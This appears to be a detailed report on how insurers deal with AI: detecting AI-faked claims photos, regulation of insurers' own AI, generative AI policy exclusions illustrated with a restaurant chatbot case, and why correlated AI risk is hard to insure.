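As a last check, a person can examine the picture or the damaged object. According to Milliman, people spot manipulated claims photos only about 50% of the time. Verisk's survey asked claims managers how confident they felt but didn't test their accuracy. Gaweda and colleagues reported in December 2025 that even experienced professionals did no better than chance. In the quiz behind the study, as described by Van der Laan, participants looked at twenty pictures of car damage, such as hail dents and broken mirrors, and decided which were real. The average score was 46%, with no significant difference between people with and without experience of fraud detection.

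Both figures amount to guessing. A reviewer who guesses catches half of the fakes but also calls half of honest customers' photos fake.

Tan and colleagues also tested 136 members of the public, who did a little better, judging 64.8% of the images correctly. But their accuracy was at chance level on images from the two strongest generators. They missed 28% of the fake car damage photos and called 38% of the real ones fake. They also called 51% of the real receipts fake. The fastest fifth of answers were 72% accurate and the slowest fifth 61%, probably because people spent longest on the images they found hardest. Half the images were fake, and participants knew that some might be, so they were probably warier than claims handlers usually are.

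People's accuracy at spotting AI-generated images varies a lot with the images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) measured 54% accuracy among 165 people on deliberately difficult images. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people averaged 85% on faces, though the generated ones came from models available in July 2025. Neither result applies directly to claims photos, such as a picture of a dented door.

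Training can help people spot generated images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 30-minute lesson, built around seven real and 50 generated images, made US government analysts better at telling the two apart. For claims staff, Insurance Business' *Can you spot the fake?* lists warning signs such as shadows that fall the wrong way, damage that doesn't fit the impact, blurred number plates and oddly empty backgrounds. Better generators will make fewer of these mistakes, so insurers would have to keep updating the lesson. People still spot some errors more easily than software does. Van der Laan gives the example of a photo of a broken wing mirror with an intact mirror visible in its reflection.

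An adjuster who visits doesn't have to judge whether a photo is real, because they can inspect the damage directly, for example by touching a ceiling to check whether it is wet. Visits can still miss fraud, since a staged crash leaves real dents, and they come too late if the claimant has already thrown away the damaged item. The main obstacle is cost, particularly after a storm, when thousands of claims arrive together.

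### Which checks insurers have adopted

In Verisk's survey of claims professionals, which ended in January 2026, 65% said their companies used AI detection tools from vendors, 58% used general consumer tools for detecting AI images, and 50% had built their own. The survey also found that 44% relied on manual review, and half of that group required it for every submission. These figures don't measure how many claims go through the tools, and some of the use may be trials. The popularity of consumer tools is a concern because, as Gaweda and colleagues warn, many online detectors require the user to upload sensitive customer data.

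Among claims managers, 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real photos or videos, but only 32% felt the same about deepfakes. Tests by Yu and colleagues suggest that the managers are overconfident about edits. When asked about their main difficulties, 38% said their tools missed too many fraudulent submissions, and 35% said the tools produced too many false alarms.

The insurer Aviva uses AI tools in its fraud work under human oversight. Verisk's duplicate search is also in use on live claims. It is unclear whether Verisk's deepfake detection is available yet. The company's July 2026 sales paper described it as coming soon, but another Verisk page already lists it as a newer capability.

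Australian insurers are still building much of their joint defence. In November 2025, the Insurance Council of Australia announced a national platform with the technology companies Shift Technology and EXL. San Jose (2025), in *ICA to build national insurance fraud detection platform*, reported that development would begin in early 2026. The platform is meant to let insurers share fraud patterns and to alert investigators in real time, starting with motor claims. In March 2026, Wood (2026), in *AI fraud arms race*, still described what the platform would do, and mentioned similar programmes in Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Insurance Business reported in October 2026 that the insurers still thought they were behind. In Britain, the fraud investigators' group IFIG has launched a platform with Verisk where insurers and investigators share intelligence, according to Verisk's *Connecting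 the dots*.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a quite accurate detector can be wrong about most of the claims it flags, because genuine claims far outnumber fake ones. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, 1% of which are fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine claims. It would flag 900 of the 1,000 fake claims and 4,950 of the 99,000 genuine ones, so only about 15% of the flagged claims would be fake.

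An insurer could also put flagged claims through a second check, such as a live video call. In this example, the second check catches 80% of the flagged fakes and wrongly fails 5% of honest claimants. If its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, 720 fakes and about 248 honest claimants fail both checks, so 74% of the claims that fail both are fake. The second check also clears 180 fakes that the detector had flagged. If the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, and the second fails half of the wrongly flagged claimants, only 23% of the claims that fail both are fake.

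A second AI model may well repeat the mistakes of the first. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the four models' errors were strongly correlated with one another, while human and model errors were largely unrelated. A person is therefore probably a better second check than another model, even if the person is no more accurate.

The table compares these examples with detectors that have the error rates Yu and colleagues measured. Those rates come from publicly circulating pictures, so they are only a rough guide to error rates on claims evidence.

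| Check applied to 100,000 claims, 1,000 of them fake | Fakes flagged | Honest claimants flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Same detector, then an independent second check | 720 | 248 | 74% |
| Same detector, then a check with similar mistakes | 720 | 2,475 | 23% |
| Average visual classifier, from Yu and colleagues | 276 | 11,484 | 2% |
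| Gemini-3.8-Flash, from Yu and colleagues | 600 | 1,554 | 28% |

How often a flag is right depends as much on the share of fakes among the claims checked as on the detector. If the insurer runs the illustrative detector only on claims that already look odd, such as those with contradictory dates, and 10% of those are fake, 67% of the flags are right.

Whether a flag is useful also depends on what the insurer does with it. Suppose each claim is worth £2,000 and a £150 visit always shows whether it is fraudulent. Visiting all 5,850 claims that the illustrative detector flags would cost about £880,000 and stop £1.8 million of fraud. Refusing them all without a visit would save that cost but withhold £9.9 million from honest customers. With the average visual classifier, even visiting would lose money, because the insurer would spend about £1.8 million to stop £550,000 of fraud.

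The 100 fakes that the illustrative detector misses would cost £200,000, or about £2 for each honest claimant, although easy payouts may attract more fraud. An honest claimant who is refused loses the whole £2,000, and may have trouble buying insurance elsewhere if the accusation goes on an industry register. Debevoise warns that such mistakes can also damage the insurer's reputation. In Verisk's survey, 36% of consumers worried about an insurer denying a legitimate claim because of a mistaken flag, and only 21% about insurers paying out on fakes.

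Both people and software raise false alarms. Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the British loss adjuster Woodgate & Clark, worries that people are dismissing genuine claim footage as AI (O'Hanlon, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries*, September 2026). If this becomes common, an honest driver's dashcam video will carry less weight. In tests by Tan and colleagues, members of the public readily called real photos fake, which suggests that her worry is realistic.

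### Rules on insurers' own AI

American regulators have begun to examine how insurers use AI, including in claims. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on how insurers should govern the AI they build, buy and use, with a special focus on unfair discrimination. The bulletin lists the kinds of documents a regulator may ask to see but sets no maximum rate of false accusations. It takes effect only in states that issue it. By spring 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had done so, according to Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026), and four states had insurance-specific rules or guidance of their own.

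The NAIC also wrote an evaluation tool to help examiners ask better questions. According to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* (2026), the tool's four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it manages the risks, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, agreed to try the tool on insurers from March to September 2026, and the NAIC expected to adopt a revised version in November. The tool creates no new duty to assess risks. Its main effect so far may be on vendors. Panellists at the NAIC's spring meeting said insurers had started pressing vendors for information about their models, and vendors were becoming more forthcoming.

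Fraud detection may still get less regulatory attention than pricing. At the same meeting, a consumer representative warned that opaque or biased AI could produce claim settlements that break state laws on unfair claims handling. Yet an NAIC working group dropped claims and fraud detection from a planned registry of outside data and model vendors, limiting it to pricing and underwriting. The group may expand the registry later. Under the current plan, a company that sells a fake-photo detector would not have to register, and the insurer that uses it would have to answer the regulator's questions.

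## The standard exclusions for generative AI in American business policies

Insurers sought permission from state regulators to stop covering their customers' use of AI during the same period that regulators were asking about AI in claims handling. Licensed insurers generally have to file new policy wording with each state's insurance department. They began filing exclusions for generative AI in August 2025, and within a year there were more than 4,000 records of these filings.

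### Silent AI cover

The exclusions target silent AI cover, which would let the fictional restaurant claim for a libellous AI-written advertisement. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that general liability, professional and cyber policies covered AI losses in this way for years. Which policy applies depends on the harm. The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that directors' and officers' cover may pay when investors sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do, and that cyber or property cover may pay when an AI logistics platform fails. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and found silent exposure in older cyber, technology, directors', employment, crime and media policies.

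Insurers dislike silent cover because they collect no premium for it. The restaurant's rate of $6 per $1,000 of sales comes from past claims, hardly any of which involved a chatbot, so the owner pays $6,000 with or without one. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. Gregory Allen quotes it in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen also cites a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. That company sells policies that explicitly cover AI losses, so it benefits when insurers and customers worry about silent cover.

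### One allergy claim under three forms

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of Verisk, writes standard wording that most American property and casualty insurers build on. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that ISO published six generative AI forms in July 2025. Three of them, dated January 2026, modify liability cover. Each insurer decides whether to attach one of these three to a policy.

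A general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for personal and advertising injury, which includes libel, invasion of privacy and copying someone's advertising idea.

- CG 40 47 removes generative AI losses from both parts.
- CG 40 48 removes them from Coverage B only.
- CG 35 08 removes injury and property damage from a separate product, the products/completed operations coverage part.

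The forms all define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code. The definition appears in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the one-page text of CG 40 48. Verisk took it from definitions used by government and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”.

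Suppose the restaurant puts a chatbot on its website, and a customer with a nut allergy asks whether the pesto contains nuts. The chatbot says no, but the kitchen makes the pesto with cashews. She eats it at the restaurant, spends two nights in hospital and sues for $90,000.

Without an AI exclusion, the insurer probably has to pay, because the policyholder did not intend the chatbot to be wrong. General liability policies cover injury from an "occurrence", which generally means an accident that the policyholder neither expected nor intended. *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* explains this definition in discussing people harmed by long use of chatbots.

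If an insurer has attached the generative AI exclusion CG 40 47 to a business's policy, it can refuse a claim for a customer's bodily injury that arose out of generative AI. The business owner would probably have to pay for a defence lawyer too.

If the insurer has attached CG 40 48 instead, the allergy claim is still covered, because that form does not change Coverage A. If the chatbot had told the customer that the café next door gave people food poisoning, the café's libel claim would come under Coverage B, and either form would exclude it.

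CG 35 08 would probably make no difference to the allergy claim. The Insurance Services Office wrote it for businesses that insure their products or finished work separately, and an ordinary general liability policy already includes this cover. But suppose the owner also bottles the pesto for shops, insures that business separately, and has a chatbot write a label that leaves out the cashews. The exclusion would then apply to a shopper's claim. Rosanes describes CG 35 08 as the form aimed at the cover contractors rely on after finishing a job. A contractor whose general liability policy includes that cover could also lose it through CG 40 47.

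### How much AI it takes

These forms exclude injury "arising out of" generative AI. Courts in many American states read that phrase as requiring only some causal link, a looser test than the one for legal fault, so insurers there do not have to show that AI was the main cause. But courts tend to read exclusions narrowly, resolve real ambiguity in the policyholder's favour, and make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies. Outcomes will therefore differ between states.

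Lawyers and brokers are warning customers about the looser reading. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing with an error that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer may argue that the exclusion applies even if the project's own staff reviewed and approved the drawing. Lathrop GPM, a law firm that represents policyholders, thinks even incidental use of an AI tool may be enough for the exclusion to apply. The table applies CG 40 47 to four versions of the restaurant case, with outcomes inferred from the wording and the general rules above.

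| What happened before the diner fell ill | Role of AI | Likely outcome under CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot told her the pesto had no nuts | Its answer led directly to the injury | Excluded |
| A waiter asked an AI assistant and passed on its wrong answer | Its answer reached her through a person | Probably excluded |
| The chatbot correctly described a nut-free sauce, but the cook used a contaminated spoon | She ordered because of a true answer | Open to dispute |
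| The owner used AI to design the menu, but typed the wrong allergen list by hand | It had no part in the mistake | Probably covered |

The definition is also open to dispute. A chatbot that shows prewritten answers when a customer presses a button is not trained on data, so it should fall outside the definition. A booking system that learns to predict which customers will cancel is harder to classify, because a prediction could count as a "response". The source of the software doesn't matter. According to MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026*, the exclusion can affect a small business through AI features in the email and document tools it already pays for. The owner may not know those features exist.

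Proof will often be the hardest part for the insurer. A chatbot usually leaves a log of its answer, but nobody may have recorded whether a supplier's employee used AI to draft a specification. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says people underestimate how hard it is to tell whether AI caused a loss, because it is so embedded in other work. Kenneally runs DLTASKOP, a firm that aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI risks.

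### Berkley's wording and a claim that only alleges AI

Some insurers wrote their own exclusions. The best known is W. R. Berkley's. *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, written by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth for National Law Review, reprints the text. It excludes claims arising out of "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", whoever used it. Its examples include promises made by a chatbot, poor staff training on AI, failure to spot AI content made by others, and a company's public statements about AI. Its definition of AI is wider than ISO's because it covers systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which could include a spam filter.

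Berkley meant this exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability insurance, the last of which covers the people who run employee benefit plans. It would not affect the allergy claim, which falls under general liability, but it could affect a professional firm.

Suppose an accountant types a wrong figure into a client's tax return by hand. The client pays a $200,000 penalty and sues, alleging that the firm let a chatbot prepare the return. The firm's records show that nobody used one. If the errors and omissions policy had wording like ISO's, the firm might lose its defence at first, because courts in many states compare the complaint with the policy to decide whether the insurer must defend. But proof that nobody used AI should restore cover for the $200,000. With Berkley's wording, the insurer can argue that the proof is irrelevant because the claim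 rests on an alleged use of AI.

Allen warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could strip a defendant of cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. Most plaintiffs have good reason not to, because an insurer is often the defendant's best source of money. The accountant's client would do better to allege careless work without mentioning the chatbot. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes this problem as classification risk, meaning that cover can depend more on how somebody pleads a claim than on the technology behind it. The danger is greatest for a defendant whose opponent wants publicity or can't explain the harm without mentioning AI. A court might also decide that a claim doesn't arise out of the alleged use of AI just because the complaint mentions it in passing.

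State regulators have rejected some AI exclusions for reasons including overly broad wording, missing or inadequate definitions, and clauses removing the duty to defend, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, which summarises a webinar by the filings-data company Insuraviews.

### Filing, approval and use

An AI exclusion goes through several steps before it can affect a claim. The insurer files a form, the state approves it or lets it take effect, and an underwriter then decides whether to attach it to a particular customer's policy. Reports that insurers have removed AI coverage from their policies often treat these steps as one.

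| Step | Published figures | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | More than 60 insurance groups, from CSIS; 4,078 state-level records by July 31, 2026, from Rosanes | Whether the insurer means to use the form |
| Approval | More than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries, from CSIS; over 41% approved and under 1% rejected, from Big “I” | Policies that carry the form |
| Legally in force | 2,369 records, from Rosanes | Policies that carry the form |
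| Attached to a policy | None | |
| Upheld by a court against a claim | None | |

The 80% comes from an April 2026 report in The Information. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that applied, and that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. Insuraviews' 41% is much lower, but its rejection rate suggests that most of the other filings were still pending or didn't need a decision. If regulators approved 41 filings for each one they rejected, they approved about 98% of those they decided. Many states also have "file and use" laws, which let an insurer use a form unless the regulator objects in time. Approval is therefore weak evidence that a regulator examined an exclusion closely.

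The count of records also exaggerates the number of decisions. If an insurance group has three companies and each files one form in 50 places, a single decision produces 150 records. Trades Coverage, the insurance marketplace whose count Rosanes reports, found at least one record in every state except Minnesota. Big “I” reports that seven insurers made more than 60% of the filings that Insuraviews reviewed, and that Liberty Mutual and AXA together made almost 28%, so the number of customers who lose cover will depend heavily on a few companies. Trades Coverage's figures leave out surplus lines insurers, which often don't have to file their wording, so the full number of exclusions is probably higher.

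About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a business has used up its main policy's limit. Suppose the restaurant has $1 million of general liability cover with no AI exclusion and a $4 million umbrella policy with one. If the allergic diner suffers brain damage and wins $3 million, the main insurer pays the first $1 million and the owner may have to pay the other $2 million. Claims of $1 million or less would not reveal the exclusion, because they would not reach the umbrella policy.

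An insurer that files an exclusion may not use it. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI claims would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. But CSIS notes that AIG has said it has no current plan to apply its exclusion. Insurers file forms to have them ready, and may attach them only to customers they consider risky.

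In 2025 George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurance start-up Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt ISO's exclusions immediately. Testudo sells the cover that those exclusions take away. In July 2026 Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write them, told Carrier Management (2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told the magazine she expected insurers to quickly adopt some kind of AI exclusion in most types of policy. She said some may hold back, because a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell, or may cover AI for an extra premium.

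### Agentic AI and the courts

Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that ISO was working on exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks as well as produce text. CSIS says in one place that Verisk is drafting them and in another that it is considering them, so it's unclear how far the work had gone. The current forms may already cover many agents. If the restaurant's agent orders cashews instead of pine nuts and a diner falls ill, the insurer can argue that the agent runs on a language model and that its order was a "response". The owner can reply that buying an ingredient is an action, and that the definition is about creating content. A separate form would settle that argument for the insurers that use it. Some insurers' own definitions already name autonomous agents.

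No court has yet given a leading ruling on the new exclusions. McMullin said so in July 2026, and in December Lyons still described the disputes as yet to come. She expects the first to involve directors' and officers' or errors and omissions policies, because much AI litigation concerns what companies tell investors about AI. Most of these are claims-made policies, so disputes over their wording can begin soon after an insurer changes it. General liability policies usually go by the date of the injury, so disputes over them may take longer to appear.

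A company can lose an argument for cover even if its policy has no AI exclusion. In February 2026 a Delaware judge decided that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction, although the plaintiffs had alleged negligent design. The case was about social media, so a court might treat a wrong answer from a restaurant's chatbot differently.

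### Do exclusions regulate AI "by withdrawal"?

Allen argues that insurance has become the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States, and that it is "regulating by withdrawal". He says insurers in older industries offered cover in return for precautions such as safer buildings, but with AI most are securing the right to remove cover without offering terms on which a customer could keep it. Because businesses often refuse to work with uninsured suppliers, he expects many firms to treat an uninsurable use of AI as almost illegal. His main example is from 2012, when American and European sanctions cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. The tankers couldn't unload because most major ports required that insurance.

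Fathom sponsored the paper. It is a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed by a state to check AI systems against set safety outcomes. Allen discloses the funding, and one of his four recommendations is that governments license such bodies. His claim that insurers can't see how their customers use AI leads fairly directly to the remedy Fathom promotes. That is a reason to check the evidence for the claim, though many insurers with no ties to Fathom make the same complaint.

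A tanker can't unload without the particular kind of cover a port checks for, but a contractor whose insurer attaches CG 40 47, the generative AI exclusion, still has a general liability policy to show clients. Gallagher warns that many public agencies assume a standard policy gives broad protection, so a contractor can seem to meet a contract's insurance requirements and still be exposed. In that case the work goes ahead because neither side notices the exclusion.

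Exclusions also can't deter firms that don't know about them. Kenneally told Hinton that most companies have lost protection they assumed they had, "unbeknownst to them" and often without notice. If she is right, exclusions are doing little to slow AI use. But she offers no survey of policyholders, her company sells a remedy, and she also warns that filing an exclusion is different from applying it. Nobody has counted the policies that carry one, so it is too early to say that most companies have lost coverage. Her claim that firms are unaware of the exclusions is more plausible, particularly for small firms. Large construction companies employ risk managers to follow changes in policy wording, while smaller contractors depend on a broker.

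Surveys don't show a decline in AI use. A US Chamber of Commerce survey reported by MoneyGeek found that the share of small businesses using generative AI rose from 23% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and 58% in 2025, but most of that growth happened under silent cover, before the exclusions. In a more recent survey of over 1,000 contracting industry leaders, 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17% in 2025, even though contractors' policies are among those where insurers have filed the most exclusions. Growth might have been faster without the exclusions, and because the change began in January 2026, it has had only one renewal cycle to affect businesses.

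Surveys show that insurance buyers want cover for AI, but not that they would give up AI without it. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, questioned 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in China, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States for a report published in October 2025. More than 90% saw a need for cover designed for AI threats, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. For the restaurant, 10% would be $600 a year. Insurers don't seem to expect firms to cut back on AI. In a mid-2025 survey of the Lloyd's of London market, 86% of underwriters expected their customers' use of AI to grow over the next two to three years. A better test of Allen's claim would be to ask firms whose insurers had added an exclusion whether they knew about it, and whether they then cancelled or changed an AI project.

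Allen also cites a Geneva Association table that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight types of corporate insurance. Cover is available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for 90. Much of this reflects the ordinary division of labour between policies, although Allen calls it a picture of the retreat. Buyers don't expect an employment policy to pay for a data breach, with or without AI. They need at least one policy to cover each risk, and the table shows some cover for bodily injury, property damage, privacy breaches and discrimination in hiring. It also dates from before ISO's general liability forms took effect. Allen himself accepts that most current policies are generally thought to cover AI, and writes that the next round of renewals "could be" the first in which exclusions are normal, so his claim is better read as a forecast.

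Allen is more convincing about what exclusions fail to do. If the restaurant's owner knows that the business will have to pay the next $90,000 allergy claim, the owner has a strong reason to test the chatbot on every dish. But an insurer that has excluded the risk has no reason to ask for the test, check the results or reward the owner with a lower premium. If the owner doesn't know about the exclusion, it has no effect on safety, and the restaurant may be unable to pay the injured diner. Allen proposes a deadline for insurers to declare, for each type of policy, whether it covers AI, excludes it or doesn't mention it. Starting in 2019, Lloyd's required its insurers to do much the same for cyber losses. Declarations would probably produce more exclusions, but customers would at least know about them.

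### Abraham and Sharkey's case for optimism

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law, expect the market to solve the problem and predict that fears about insuring AI liability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". One reason is that several kinds of liability policy already provide silent cover. They also expect affirmative AI cover, which explicitly promises to pay for AI losses, to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber cover began with very small products and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They want courts to consider each kind of AI liability separately, so that a problem with insuring one kind doesn't make all of them look uninsurable.

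For now, the argument from silent cover is strong. In a Gallagher survey reported in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI, and older policies without an exclusion may well pay for some of them. But that cover shrinks each time an insurer adds CG 40 47 to a policy. Abraham and Sharkey had a draft ready in November 2025, two months before the forms' edition date, so they were predicting how the market would respond to exclusions that had barely come into use.

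The argument for separate categories fits the ISO forms quite well. An insurer worried about deepfakes and libel can attach CG 40 48, a much narrower exclusion than CG 40 47, and still cover the allergic diner's injury. Insurers also have a commercial reason to be selective, because customers can move to a competitor with a milder exclusion.

The comparison with cyber insurance depends more on when separate cover becomes available. According to Rosanes, businesses could already buy separate cyber cover when ISO dealt with cyber risk in its standard policy. Affirmative AI policies exist, but Trades Coverage found no standalone product from a state-licensed insurer that restores the cover contractors lose to the exclusions. Allen accepts that recent products give the optimists some support, but notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. He says most of his recommendations would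 only hasten the market that Abraham and Sharkey expect, by giving insurers better information.

The exclusions could become the bargain that Allen finds missing. The Insuraviews presenters predicted that insurers will split them into two types, one excluding all AI losses and the other restoring cover for customers whose AI use is disclosed and auditable. Under the second type, the restaurant would keep its cover for allergy claims if it told the insurer about the chatbot and kept a record of the chatbot's answers.

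## Why cover is scarce: shared models, large lawsuits and OpenAI's policy

Most corporate insurance buyers in the Geneva Association's survey wanted AI cover. Some insurers now sell it, but the amounts they offer are small compared with the largest AI lawsuits. Generative AI does badly on the test insurers have long used to judge whether they can take on a new risk.

### Berliner's nine tests

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. A restaurant kitchen fire scores well on all nine. Fires start by accident, thousands of restaurants have had one, the value of the building limits the damage, and an inspector can check the extractor hood.

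*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the Geneva Association report that the survey comes from, applied the nine tests to generative AI.

| Test | What makes a risk insurable | Generative AI, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Hard to judge without systematic checks on outputs |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can afford the worst case | Fails: faulty AI-written code could disrupt many services at once |
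| Average loss | The typical claim is moderate | Fails: fines and misinformation could make claims very large |
| Frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | Little data now, probably enough in the medium term |
| Information | The insurer knows almost as much as the customer | Fails: insurers struggle to verify the risk or the customer's precautions |
| Premium | It covers the insurer's costs and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
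| Limit | Customers find it high enough | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Law | Cover is legal | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues single out the three failures in their report's summary. CSIS relies on the same assessment, but one passage lists frequency as a failure instead of average loss. CSIS's longer discussion lists the correct three, with five weaker concerns and one pass among the other tests.

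Jia and colleagues call the ratings "inherently subjective". They also rate all of generative AI together, although liability insurers routinely handle claims as large as the allergic diner's $90,000. The worst cases they describe involve healthcare, finance or software that many firms share. They still urge insurers to try out small products before they have perfect data, rather than stay away.

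### What insurers know about their customers' AI

CSIS considers the failure of the information test the most important, because fixing it would make the others easier to fix. The best evidence comes from a mid-2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, which asked about 65 ways AI might lead to a claim. *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) reports 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Many respondents found the questions difficult. According to the association's full report, insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI". They collect little data on it when they sell a policy, and have few claims to learn from.

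The underwriters were nevertheless fairly relaxed. Only 18% of responses rated customers' AI safety procedures as inadequate. When asked about professionals who give clients wrong advice because of AI, 89% thought existing precautions were adequate, although 58% thought a loss could reach the policy's full limit. The samples are tiny, since even the four scenarios with the most responses, the only ones the association analysed, had between six and 19 each. The 58% is probably 11 people. The underwriters' confidence in customers' precautions is also weak evidence, because insurers who can't see how a customer uses AI can't know how well the customer tests it.

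Insurers can often assess a company's cyber security from public data, but AI use mostly happens inside the company, as Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine points out in the Geneva Association report. Underwriters have begun to send questionnaires about staff training, acceptable use and human review, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, but these still rely on the customer's own answers.

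The Geneva Association's survey also hints at adverse selection. Firms that used generative AI most often, or had suffered severe failures with it, were more interested in cover than other firms. But a careful firm that depends heavily on AI also has more to insure, so strong interest alone doesn't show that a customer is a bad risk.

### Why one shared fault is harder to insure than many separate ones

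The insurer in the earlier example has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3.1 losses, which is about $3 million.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers rely on the same AI model, and the only possible loss is from a fault in that model that hits them all at once. Each customer's chance of a loss is still 1%, and the average yearly cost is still $10 million. But the standard deviation is $1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or nearly $100 million, because each year the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing.

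Selling more policies doesn't reduce the standard deviation of losses per policy when the losses share one cause, because every new customer suffers the loss in the same year as the rest. If the losses were independent, selling ten times as many policies would cut it by about two-thirds.

Such cover is scarce because it is expensive to provide. Suppose the insurer must always have enough money for the worst year it plans for, and its investors want a 10% yearly return. In the independent case, it might plan for 25 losses, a number it should exceed less than once in 10,000 years. In the shared case, it has to plan for $1 billion. It could collect $100 million in premiums and hold $900 million of investors' money. Each year, the premiums would then have to cover a $90 million return for investors and an average loss of $10 million.

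| 1,000 policies with a $1 million limit | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | About $3 million | Nearly $100 million |
| Worst year the insurer plans for | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per policy, before running costs | About $11,400 | $100,000 |

Few businesses would pay $100,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

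Most real AI risks fall between these two cases. A thousand restaurants with the same chatbot have different menus and customers, so a wrong answer about one restaurant's pesto may not be repeated at the others. An outage, a security hole or a bad update to the model is more likely to affect them all. But even if the shared model accounts for only a tenth of each customer's risk, the standard deviation is still about $32 million, ten times the figure for independent risks.

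Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". CSIS gives no example of an AI fault that has done this, but compares the risk to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a security company's faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world. CSIS also argues that shared losses are a bigger problem in AI than in cyber insurance, though the CrowdStrike case suggests that cyber insurers already face a similar problem.

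An insurer can reduce the danger by offering low limits. If each policy pays at most $100,000, the shared fault costs $100 million instead of $1 billion, but customers get a tenth of the protection. The insurer can also spread its customers across models. With four unrelated models and 250 customers on each, one fault costs $250 million and the standard deviation of total losses falls to about $50 million. To do this, the insurer must know which model each customer uses, and insurers at Lloyd's collect little of that information. Governments agreed to bear part of the largest losses from nuclear accidents and terrorism, which pose a similar problem.

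A shared fault can also cause many losses under a single policy. Francis-Pike and colleagues, summarising another Lloyd's Market Association report, warn that insurers and customers may disagree over whether an AI tool's repeated errors are one claim or many. Suppose an accountancy firm has professional liability cover of $1 million per claim and $3 million per year, with a $25,000 deductible on each claim. Its AI tool makes the same mistake in ten tax returns, costing each client $300,000. If the errors are one claim, the insurer pays $1 million. If they are ten, it pays $2.75 million. If the mistake instead costs 50 clients $30,000 each, the firm is better off with one claim, because the insurer pays $1 million for one claim but only $250,000 for 50, after subtracting the deductible from each.

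### From C$812 to $1.5 billion

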